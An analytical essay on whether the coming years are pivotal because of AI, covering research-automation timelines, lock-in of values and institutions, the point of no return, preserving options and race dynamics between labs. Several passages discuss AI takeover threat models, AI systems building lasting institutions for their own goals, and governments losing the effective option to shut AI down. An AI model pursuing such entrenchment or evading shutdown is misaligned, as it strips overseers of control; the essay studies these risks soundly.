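1. AI that can replace human researchers may arrive soon.
2. Such AI could fix values, institutions or control over the world for a very long time.
3. What becomes fixed depends on choices that people make before then.
4. People alive now can change those choices for the better.
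5. Later people won't have an equal or better chance to do so.

The argument needs all five premises. If AI makes nothing permanent, its arrival could be the biggest event of the century and still have little effect on later ones. If AI does make things permanent but nobody can affect which, the period is pivotal but the people in it have no influence. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 17 per cent, which is high enough for a donor to take seriously.

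### How soon AI could replace researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of intellectual work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do. This hardly affects the total while AI's share is small, but AI soon accounts for most of it. If people do 100 units of research a year and AI does 1, and the human figure grows by 4 per cent a year while AI's grows tenfold, the yearly total goes from 101 to 114, then 208, then more than 1,100.

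Their evidence was that each year developers had been using about 4.5 times as much computing power to train leading models, while better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, added perhaps another factor of three. Together, these gains were equivalent to multiplying computing power by over 30 every year. In a forum post, *Is there anything we can do*, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI speeds up its own development.

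Some of the best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

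METR gave several reasons for caution. The tasks in its index are easy to check, so the index may overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast by comparison. AI was mostly assisting human researchers, not replacing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

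Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its predictions forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development by a substantial amount. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers and no people over the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They tried several methods:

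| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in how well AI chooses research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in what staff say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's earlier model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

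These dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. They draw heavily on data from one company, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts. The group's record is another reason for caution. In December 2025 it had moved its date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. As recently as August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even in the most aggressive version of their model at that time, the acceleration they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening. Such a large error is a reason to expect faster progress than before, but also to trust the new dates less.

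Getting faster at tasks with checkable answers doesn't show that AI can run a research programme by itself. This is a better objection than that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who dismissed the group's original 2025 scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", which now looks much too strong. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields that depend on expensive or slow experiments. The cause of the acceleration also matters, because a gain from a new technique may run out, whereas a gain from AI helping with research could lead to further gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

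Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reviewed the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates a lot. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

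The arrival of advanced AI in 2027 would confirm the first premise and rule out any plan that needs ten years of preparation. It would not settle whether AI makes anything permanent, whether the result depends on people's choices, or whether anyone outside a few companies and governments can affect it. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, though people could still choose to.

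### How a choice could become permanent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does better than most skilled adults at a wide range of intellectual tasks. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if people were notably uncertain beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and are much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, prefers this definition because the word "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, which he thinks leaves out the most important cases, in which the people in power could change society but never will. A locked-in feature can go on changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might look very different in a thousand years, but which country won could still affect how good the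 future was.

Like García-Montoya and Mahoney's definition of a critical event, this definition of lock-in leaves out decisive choices that everyone saw coming.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from people. By the law of total variance, this means about a third of today's variance comes from differences between the ways this century could go. Some of those differences are due to luck, so the figure is an estimate of how much this century will settle, not how much anyone can influence.

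Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could keep an institution stable by preserving information about its goals, carrying out those goals and preventing disruption. MacAskill describes how this might work if one country or alliance dominated the world and wanted to keep a constitution forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make sure that all AI soldiers and police obeyed it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all, and occasionally reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't drifted. This would be like asking Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

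This plan requires reliably giving an AGI the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. But failure would not necessarily prevent lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that AI systems might set up lasting institutions to serve their own goals.

AI could also remove many of the things that have brought past regimes to an end:

| What has changed societies in the past | What could put a stop to it |
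|---|---|
| Rulers grow old and die | Digital minds with backup copies, or much longer lives |
| New generations have different values | The ability to choose the values of AI systems and perhaps of children |
| People change their minds | The ability to make oneself certain of a belief forever |
| Subjects rebel | AI soldiers that always obey, or a population designed to approve of its rulers |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Reaching a point where there is little left to invent |
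| Foreign powers invade | A single dominant power, or weapons that favour defenders |

Settling space is the other mechanism that *Beyond Existential Risk* considers most plausible. A group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are huge, aiming across light-years is difficult, and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would keep almost everything, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could come soon after an intelligence explosion, since sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

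### Doubts about whether anything lasts

Persistence sceptics think that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. They note that empires and religions have come and gone, and think that even a world dictatorship would end. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that history will settle. Any such reason has to come from the mechanisms in the table, each of which removes a known source of change but may not remove unknown ones.

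As with extinction, even a tiny constant risk of collapse adds up. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 1.4 million. No human institution has shown anything close to that stability.

A commenter on *Is there anything we can do* argued more specifically that, because signals can't travel faster than light, a culture spread over many star systems couldn't stay in close enough contact to keep its parts from diverging. This is a good objection to the idea of a single culture lasting forever. It is a weaker objection to MacAskill's broader claim, because colonies that drift apart may still end up very different from those another founder would have sent.

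Persistence sceptics would also have to change their priorities to be consistent. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, so preventing it would mainly affect the kind of civilisation that followed, which sceptics say nobody can predictably influence. Even without such an AI, human extinction might not leave the world empty. MacAskill guesses that if most other mammals survived, there would be a more than even chance of another species building a civilisation, and that if no other species did so, there would be about an even chance of aliens eventually settling this part of the universe. If both chances were one half, the region would stay empty a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than it first seems.

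### Whether different choices lead to the same place

Lasting institutions would still matter little if every society ended up in much the same condition. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. Early choices would then matter only if they affected whether a civilisation was good enough to approach it.

One argument for this view is that the future could be very rich, and very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even someone with only a weak wish to do good might spend nearly everything on it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that people may spend their wealth on mistaken ideals, such as endless temples to a favourite god, or on competing to be richer than one another. An immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change their mind. Different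 groups could also control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share well.

These replies seem to show that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that the outcomes would differ greatly. People with excellent AI advice and time to reflect might agree on more than they do now.

If outcomes do differ, reducing the risk of a catastrophe can conflict with improving the future that follows. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects of an action:

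change in expected value = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

Here P and P′ are the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the action, and K and K′ are the expected values of the future if people avoid it. Suppose that forming a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0, but would permanently make society more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. If K is 100, the lower risk adds 1 to the expected value and the more authoritarian society subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4.

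### Passing the point of no return without noticing

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has argued that the point of no return can come before any visible takeover by AI. For anyone trying to prevent a takeover, the important moment is when they lose the ability to do so, and everything may still look normal then.

Suppose a parliament has the legal right to shut down its country's most powerful AI systems at any time until 2040. In 2027 it could do this with little disruption. By 2032, hospitals, banks and the army depend on the systems, ministers take advice from them, and no majority would vote to switch them off. The parliament's legal option set still includes a shutdown, and somebody could still physically cut the power. But the effective option set, meaning the options people would use if they had reason to, no longer includes one. If only a shutdown could correct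 a serious mistake, the last chance to correct one came before 2032, even though the legal right lasts until 2040. Losing that chance raises the stakes of decisions made while a shutdown was still a realistic option.

MacAskill imagines leaders who can at first secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether they can keep power indefinitely depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20 and 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and continues to halve as each period doubles, their chance of keeping power forever is about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent for each of these lengthening periods, they will almost certainly lose power eventually, but they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting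 more than 10,000 years.

The decisive event in this scenario is the one that secures the first ten years, and it can happen before any technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. The founders of the United States might turn out to have reached it, if the country leads in developing superintelligence and later AI-enforced institutions preserve a recognisable form of the founders' liberal values.

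An intelligence explosion would also give leaders reasons to introduce widespread surveillance, which would help them contain new weapons and persuasive new ideologies. A government could introduce it as a temporary safety measure and later see no reason to give it up.

The trouble with this idea is that people can almost always claim that the point of no return is near or has passed, and such claims are hard to disprove. An effective option set depends on a prediction about what people will do, which can be wrong. For example, a disaster might persuade the parliament to vote for a shutdown after all. Anyone who says the point has passed therefore needs to explain why no likely event would change enough minds.

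People may find out late that AI has crossed a threshold, at least a lesser one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass the full point of no return in 2027.

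As with the polluted lake, people may be unable to tell whether the decisive moment has already passed. If it has, the stakes of today's decisions are lower than they appear, however much is happening in AI.

### Who can affect the result

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can improve their prospects now, for instance by making it harder for a few people to seize control of AI. But it is not always clear which actions help. Slowing down one company might give everyone more time to think, or it might let a less careful rival take the lead. Someone who helped set up the strong world government to prevent extinction would have made the future permanently worse.

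Influence is also very unequal. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. In an assessment that ran until the end of October, METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating, but most of the data came from before the appeal, so the finding doesn't show that the appeal failed. Still, if the head of a leading AI company needs rivals and governments to agree before the industry slows down, a typical donor or voter can't expect to do much alone.

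Outsiders also know less. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. His defence is reasonable, but it leaves most of the public to judge one of the main facts about their situation largely on trust. Like MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, they may be living at a pivotal time without knowing enough to make use of it.

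If powerful AI arrives early, most people could have less influence over it, even though the stakes for civilisation may be higher. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2027, hoping to work on AI policy, will finish in 2031. They may be in time to help if AI replaces human researchers in 2034, but if that happens in 2027, the important decisions may fall to people who already hold senior jobs in AI companies and governments. Millions of people could still influence those decisions together, through elections or public pressure, even if each person's share was tiny.

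### Which problems can wait for better advice

Many people who expect superintelligence think that alignment, or giving AI the right goals, is the only problem that needs solving beforehand, because aligned superintelligence could then solve the rest. If they are right, people a few years from now will be better placed than people today to deal with almost everything else, and the fifth premise fails for every problem except alignment.

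MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems can't wait for help from advanced AI, and they give three conditions for identifying them. A problem may arise before the help does, as a new biological weapon might. The chance to solve it may pass before the help arrives, even if the problem itself comes later. Or people may be able to act now to get the help sooner, improve it or change who gets to use it. For example, governments whose rules make it hard for officials to use advanced AI could change those rules in advance. A problem that meets none of these conditions is a good candidate for leaving until later.

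Chances to solve a problem can close early because precedents are hard to overturn or institutions take years to change. They can also close because people learn too much. Suppose two rival countries each have an even chance of dominating the world after AGI arrives. To each of them, having all the power is worth 12, having half is worth 10 and having none is worth 0. The gamble is worth 6 on average, so both would rather agree to share. Once it is clear which country will win, that country expects 12 and has no reason to accept 10. Waiting for information usually improves a decision, but here it prevents an agreement that both countries would have wanted.

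Rapid change makes it harder to wait for good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast, while people think no faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having only 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

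Postponing a decision may be worthwhile even if the opportunity to make it could disappear. Suppose people today have a 50 per cent chance of settling some question well, and people with AI advice will have a 90 per cent chance if it is still open. Suppose also that if the opportunity is lost before then, someone else will certainly settle the question badly. Waiting is better as long as the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 44 per cent. For a question such as how to divide distant galaxies, it might be best to make sure that nobody settles it soon, but waiting to agree on sharing power could easily mean losing the only chance to do so.

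The case for the fifth premise is therefore much stronger for some problems than for others, and it depends on who counts as later people. If AI locks in the main institutions during the 2030s, people living centuries afterwards will have little say in them, however wise they are. But most of the people who will make the decisions in the 2030s are alive today, and they will know more by then. As with Parfit's next few centuries, a pivotal decade gives a donor reason to spend this year only if the chance to help is also likely to end soon. The evidence on timing makes this possible but not clear.

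## Keeping options open as a policy

People who can't tell which decisions are urgent, or what the right decision would be, may prefer to keep their options open. Advocates of preventing extinction, of postponing humanity's lasting decisions and of preparing governments to regulate AI have all appealed to this idea. But keeping an option open is useful only if somebody will still have it later, will know more by then and will use it well. Even then, the losses from waiting may outweigh the benefit.

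### Survival as an option

Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good can still argue for preventing extinction, because extinction is irreversible. If people survive, their descendants can find out whether the future is worth having, and end civilisation if it isn't. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider a milder version of this argument in which descendants only have to decide whether to settle space. Most of the beings who might ever live would live there, so staying on Earth would prevent most of the harm from a bad future.

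Descendants would need to make this decision better than people could today, which would require better values or a better understanding of what settling space would be like. They would also have to act on what they knew, perhaps against strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough to stop every group that wanted to go. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a little progress on each would not be enough, because people would hold back only if they passed a fairly high threshold on all of them.

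The main objection is that people wise and well organised enough to choose to stop would probably run a decent civilisation anyway. The worst futures, where stopping would do the most good, are likely to be controlled by cruel or indifferent rulers, or by AI with the wrong goals, and none of these would choose to stop.

Suppose extinction is worth 0. If humanity survives, there is a 60 per cent chance of a good future worth 100, a 20 per cent chance of a mildly bad one worth −20, and a 20 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −180. If nobody ever ends a bad future, survival is worth 20 on average.

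| Chance that people end a mildly bad future | Chance that they end a terrible one | Value of the option | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40 | 60 |
| 41% | 41% | 16.4 | 36.4 |
| 80% | 2% | 3.9 | 23.9 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20 |

The average chance that people use the option is 41 per cent in both middle rows, but the option is worth less than a quarter as much when they use it mainly in the mildly bad futures. They might also end a good future by mistake. With the chances in the third row, a 6.5 per cent risk of that mistake would cancel the option's value.

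This argument has to persuade people who expect survival to be bad. Suppose a pessimist gives the good future a 40 per cent chance and each of the bad ones 30 per cent, so that survival without the option is worth −20. The option would have to be worth more than 20 to change the pessimist's mind, but with the chances in the third row it is worth about 6.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion. In their own model, where the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth 0.07. They still think that preventing extinction is good on most moral views, but mainly for other reasons:

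- Future people will probably share some of the aims we would have after careful reflection, or care about things that are neutral to us. They are much less likely to want the exact opposite of what we would want.
- Space may not stay empty without us. If a pessimist values human settlement at −20, but thinks there is an even chance that something worth −30 would replace it, extinction is worth −15 and survival is only 5 worse.
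- The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve.
- Work to prevent extinction often promotes peace and coordination, which would also help later people to make good decisions.

The first of these matters most, and it is open to doubt. People who keep animals in factory farms don't want them to suffer, but the animals suffer anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could be devastating, though they expect deliberate attempts to do good to outweigh them. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how good the future will be, and someone who accepts it has little need for the option.

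Humanity also loses the option to stay at home once settlers leave for distant stars, because nobody could recall them. A pessimist who wants later people to have a real choice may therefore do more good by working on who will be in charge and how they will decide than by ensuring that somebody survives.

### Postponing lasting decisions

Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to work out what a flourishing society would be, a period they call the long reflection. In *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill treats the long reflection as one example of a viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be.

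MacAskill compares this with people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know to head for higher ground. He contrasts it with aiming for a particular utopia, since every generation has been confident about the perfect society and later generations have found its ideas appalling. He also contrasts it with just solving the most urgent problem at each moment. That approach gives no guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, and it could lead people to take quick gains at the expense of the long run.

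Some things would be useful to a society whatever its goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help people choose well. A wide range of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and they should come to accept the better arguments over time. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

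Stability conflicts with keeping options open, because a society that nobody can easily overturn has closed some of them. Closing some options need not be a mistake. In the savings problem that Amador and colleagues studied, a person could do best by ruling out the lowest levels of saving and leaving the rest open. A viatopia could similarly rule out conquest and leave other questions to debate. But people would have to agree now on what to rule out, and MacAskill presents his list as provisional.

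It is doubtful that a long reflection could happen. Civilisations have mostly followed the immediate interests of the people in them, and one determined group could end the reflection by settling space or building a forbidden machine. Preventing this would take strong limits on what people may do and someone to enforce them. Even if everyone waited, they might never agree, or a bad argument might persuade them.

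Whoever enforces the delay could make it permanent, since they could always justify staying in power by saying that more time for reflection was needed. An authority strong enough to stop anyone else from making an irreversible choice could also make one itself. Delay would also tend to preserve the distribution of wealth and territory that existed when it began.

These dangers limit how long the reflection should last. In the earlier example about waiting for AI advice, postponing a decision was worthwhile only if the total risk of losing the chance to make it was below about 44 per cent. If the risk of a catastrophe or a takeover is 1 per cent a year, the total reaches that level after about 58 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, it takes nearly 600 years. A reflection lasting many thousands of years would need a level of safety no society has come close to.

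A more general worry is that the same reasoning might have persuaded people in 1750 to postpone the Industrial Revolution, which was also irreversible. Caution might have been reasonable then, given what people knew. But they would have learned little about factories by waiting, and millions would have stayed poor in the meantime. The case for postponing a decision is much stronger when people have a definite way to learn more about it and can tolerate the present for a while. Deciding who should own distant galaxies seems to meet both conditions, but deciding whether to use a new medicine usually does not.

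### Preparing governments to act

A more modest proposal is to give governments better options without asking the world to wait. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI assume that AI may bring changes at least as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

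They recommend that:

- companies report the risks of their models to a government office and publish the less sensitive information, with auditors checking that they follow their own safety plans
- the law protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law
- agencies and allied governments set up secure ways to share information, and competition authorities let companies share safety findings
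- regulators be able to update the definitions in AI rules, and some rules take effect only when a specified event occurs
- governments test advanced models and support independent testers
- governments set security standards that make models harder to steal
- agencies hire more experts than they need at present, perhaps with a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies
- Congress not override state AI laws until it has decided on a federal approach.

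California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the argument for flexible definitions. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A regulator could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, while the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

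The advice to Congress is closest to the economists' idea of option value. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which in its original form would have lasted ten years. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so it would probably not have reversed the moratorium or replaced it with federal rules. If Congress waits, it can still override the states later, when it knows which of their laws cause problems.

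Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they think governments should spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over. This conclusion is hasty because the value of a 5 per cent chance depends on the size of the improvement. Governments also have limited attention and political support as well as limited money, so they have to compare a measure with other ways to make the transition go well.

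Critics may object that regulators with more power to act will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise regulators, and that gathering information and hiring experts are hard to abuse. They take the danger of governments misusing AI to entrench themselves more seriously, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They also accept that letting agencies change rules quickly can weaken democratic control, but think an unprepared government would be more likely to take drastic, undemocratic measures. Some critics would rely on private regulators, but Winter and Bullock reply that a competent public office would still have to license and supervise them.

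Governments need expertise to use the option well. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. A commenter on a shorter article by Bullock (2026) saw a similar problem in the United States. A Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which the commenter thought would make it very hard for the agency to build an expert staff.

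Another commenter thought the harder problem was deciding when to exercise the option. If a government keeps improving its ability to act but always finds the evidence too uncertain, it gets the same result as a government that never prepared. Of the options Winter and Bullock list, rules with triggers address this problem best, because legislators can agree on the trigger before they know which companies it will affect. But somebody has to notice when the trigger has been met. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold nearly four months after the date it was assessing.

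The strategy sacrifices little innovation, as Winter and Bullock say, but waiting has other drawbacks. While governments prepare, companies may grow more powerful, and hospitals and armies may come to depend on those companies' systems, which makes later regulation harder. If AI that can replace researchers arrives in 2027, governments will also have very little time to build institutions that take years to set up. Most of the measures are cheap, so they would be worth having whether or not AI arrives that soon, but if it does, they could not replace decisions about AI itself.

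### Slowing AI to learn first

Some people would therefore slow down AI development while researchers learn how to make AI safe. As with the valley, developers who wait can still release a powerful system next year, but those who release one now may be unable to take it back. In both cases, it matters whether information arrives with time or only through building.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both ways of learning. A technology is either good or harmful, and a firm that has scaled it up can't scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology based on its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. It raises this limit as it learns more.

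No other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ in this way. If the firm stays below the limit, that is because it has learned something discouraging or expects to learn more by waiting, and either way society benefits too. But the model assumes that there is only one firm and that the regulator can always enforce the limit.

Trying a technology on a small scale can combine the two ways of learning. In Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm can adopt AI fully, run a small trial or wait. Rapid progress makes today's systems go out of date sooner, which can be a reason to delay full adoption while experimenting more. This approach works for a business choosing software, but it is less helpful to a developer if even a small trial of a new system could cause a catastrophe.

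How much a delay achieves depends on how quickly safety research progresses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1 per cent a month, but can delay development by only 12 months before a rival catches up.

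In that scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the lab's computing power. One way to meet both limits is to do safety research first and develop the models afterwards. Safety research done later might be more productive, but the earlier models would have less protection. Starting late is also less of a setback than it seems, because computing power quadruples in a year. A lab that begins a year late can repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety.

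If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan took the main figures from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If research were less than about 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

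The case against delay is that people are dying in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, remaining life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy compared with never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

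These figures compare launching now with never launching, but the more realistic alternative is to launch later. In Bostrom's model, each person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a year's wait. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch then rises from 80 to about 83 per cent, so waiting is better. If the work would cut the risk only to 19 per cent, the chance falls to about 79 per cent, so launching now is better.

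Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a long wait is unnecessary, and so does very slow progress because a long wait achieves little. Bostrom also assumes that safety research will speed up greatly once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. If researchers can also test the system, they should launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance. This is another example of the value of information, and Bostrom notes that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge will act on the results.

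Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. This assumption matters more than any of the numbers. If a successful launch next year would be as good for humanity as one today, the only downside of waiting a year is the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, cutting the danger of the launch from 20 to 19 per cent easily justifies the wait. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be justified on such a view. Even *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which warns that it is rational for selfish actors to take larger risks than humanity as a whole should, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

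In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI might kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom is right that delay has victims. Still, people may reasonably refuse a gamble that would raise their life expectancy, and adding up years of life does not show that anyone is entitled to take the gamble for them.

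### When a rival can move first

In all these models of delay, someone decides when to launch and can keep to that decision. Waiting has less value if a rival can take the opportunity in the meantime. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too.

Suppose two labs each have a system ready, and the first to release one wins a market worth 100. If they release at the same time, each has an even chance of winning. A system released today has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would destroy the market and cost each lab 50. A year of testing would remove the danger, and its only downside is the risk that the other lab releases first.

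A lab with no rival should wait, because releasing after the tests is worth 100, while releasing today is worth 80 minus 10, or 70. The table shows what happens with a rival, and what changes if a disaster would reduce each lab's payoff by 200.

| What the lab does | Disaster costs 50, rival waits | Disaster costs 50, rival releases | Disaster costs 200, rival waits | Disaster costs 200, rival releases |
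|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50 | −10 | 50 | −40 |
| Releases today | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

If a disaster costs 50, a lab does better by releasing today whatever its rival does, even though the information from testing is as valuable as before. Both labs therefore release and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both waited.

If the rival is going to release today, the lab is better off by 40 if it releases than if it waits, whether the harm from a disaster is 50 or 200. The lab will suffer from the rival's disaster either way, so the size of the harm doesn't affect the comparison. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter a race that has already begun. Tan contrasts this with ordinary investment, where a firm that moves too soon loses only its own money,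 and where rivals facing enough uncertainty may both hold back.

Tan's conclusion depends on each side expecting the other to go ahead. If a disaster means a loss of 200 and the rival is waiting, releasing is worth 40 and waiting is worth 50, so the size of the disaster does deter release. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find the same for a race that hasn't started, where cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of being first. Fear of disaster can therefore lead rivals to hold back, but only if each expects the other to do the same.

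An agreement serves a different purpose in each half of the table. If the loss from a disaster is 50, each lab would gain 20 by secretly breaking a promise to wait. Suppose that if the other lab finds out in time, it releases too, and both get 30. A lab then gains by cheating only if the chance of being caught in time is below one half, so the agreement needs inspectors. If the loss is 200, neither lab gains by cheating on a partner that is waiting, but each will wait only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will too.

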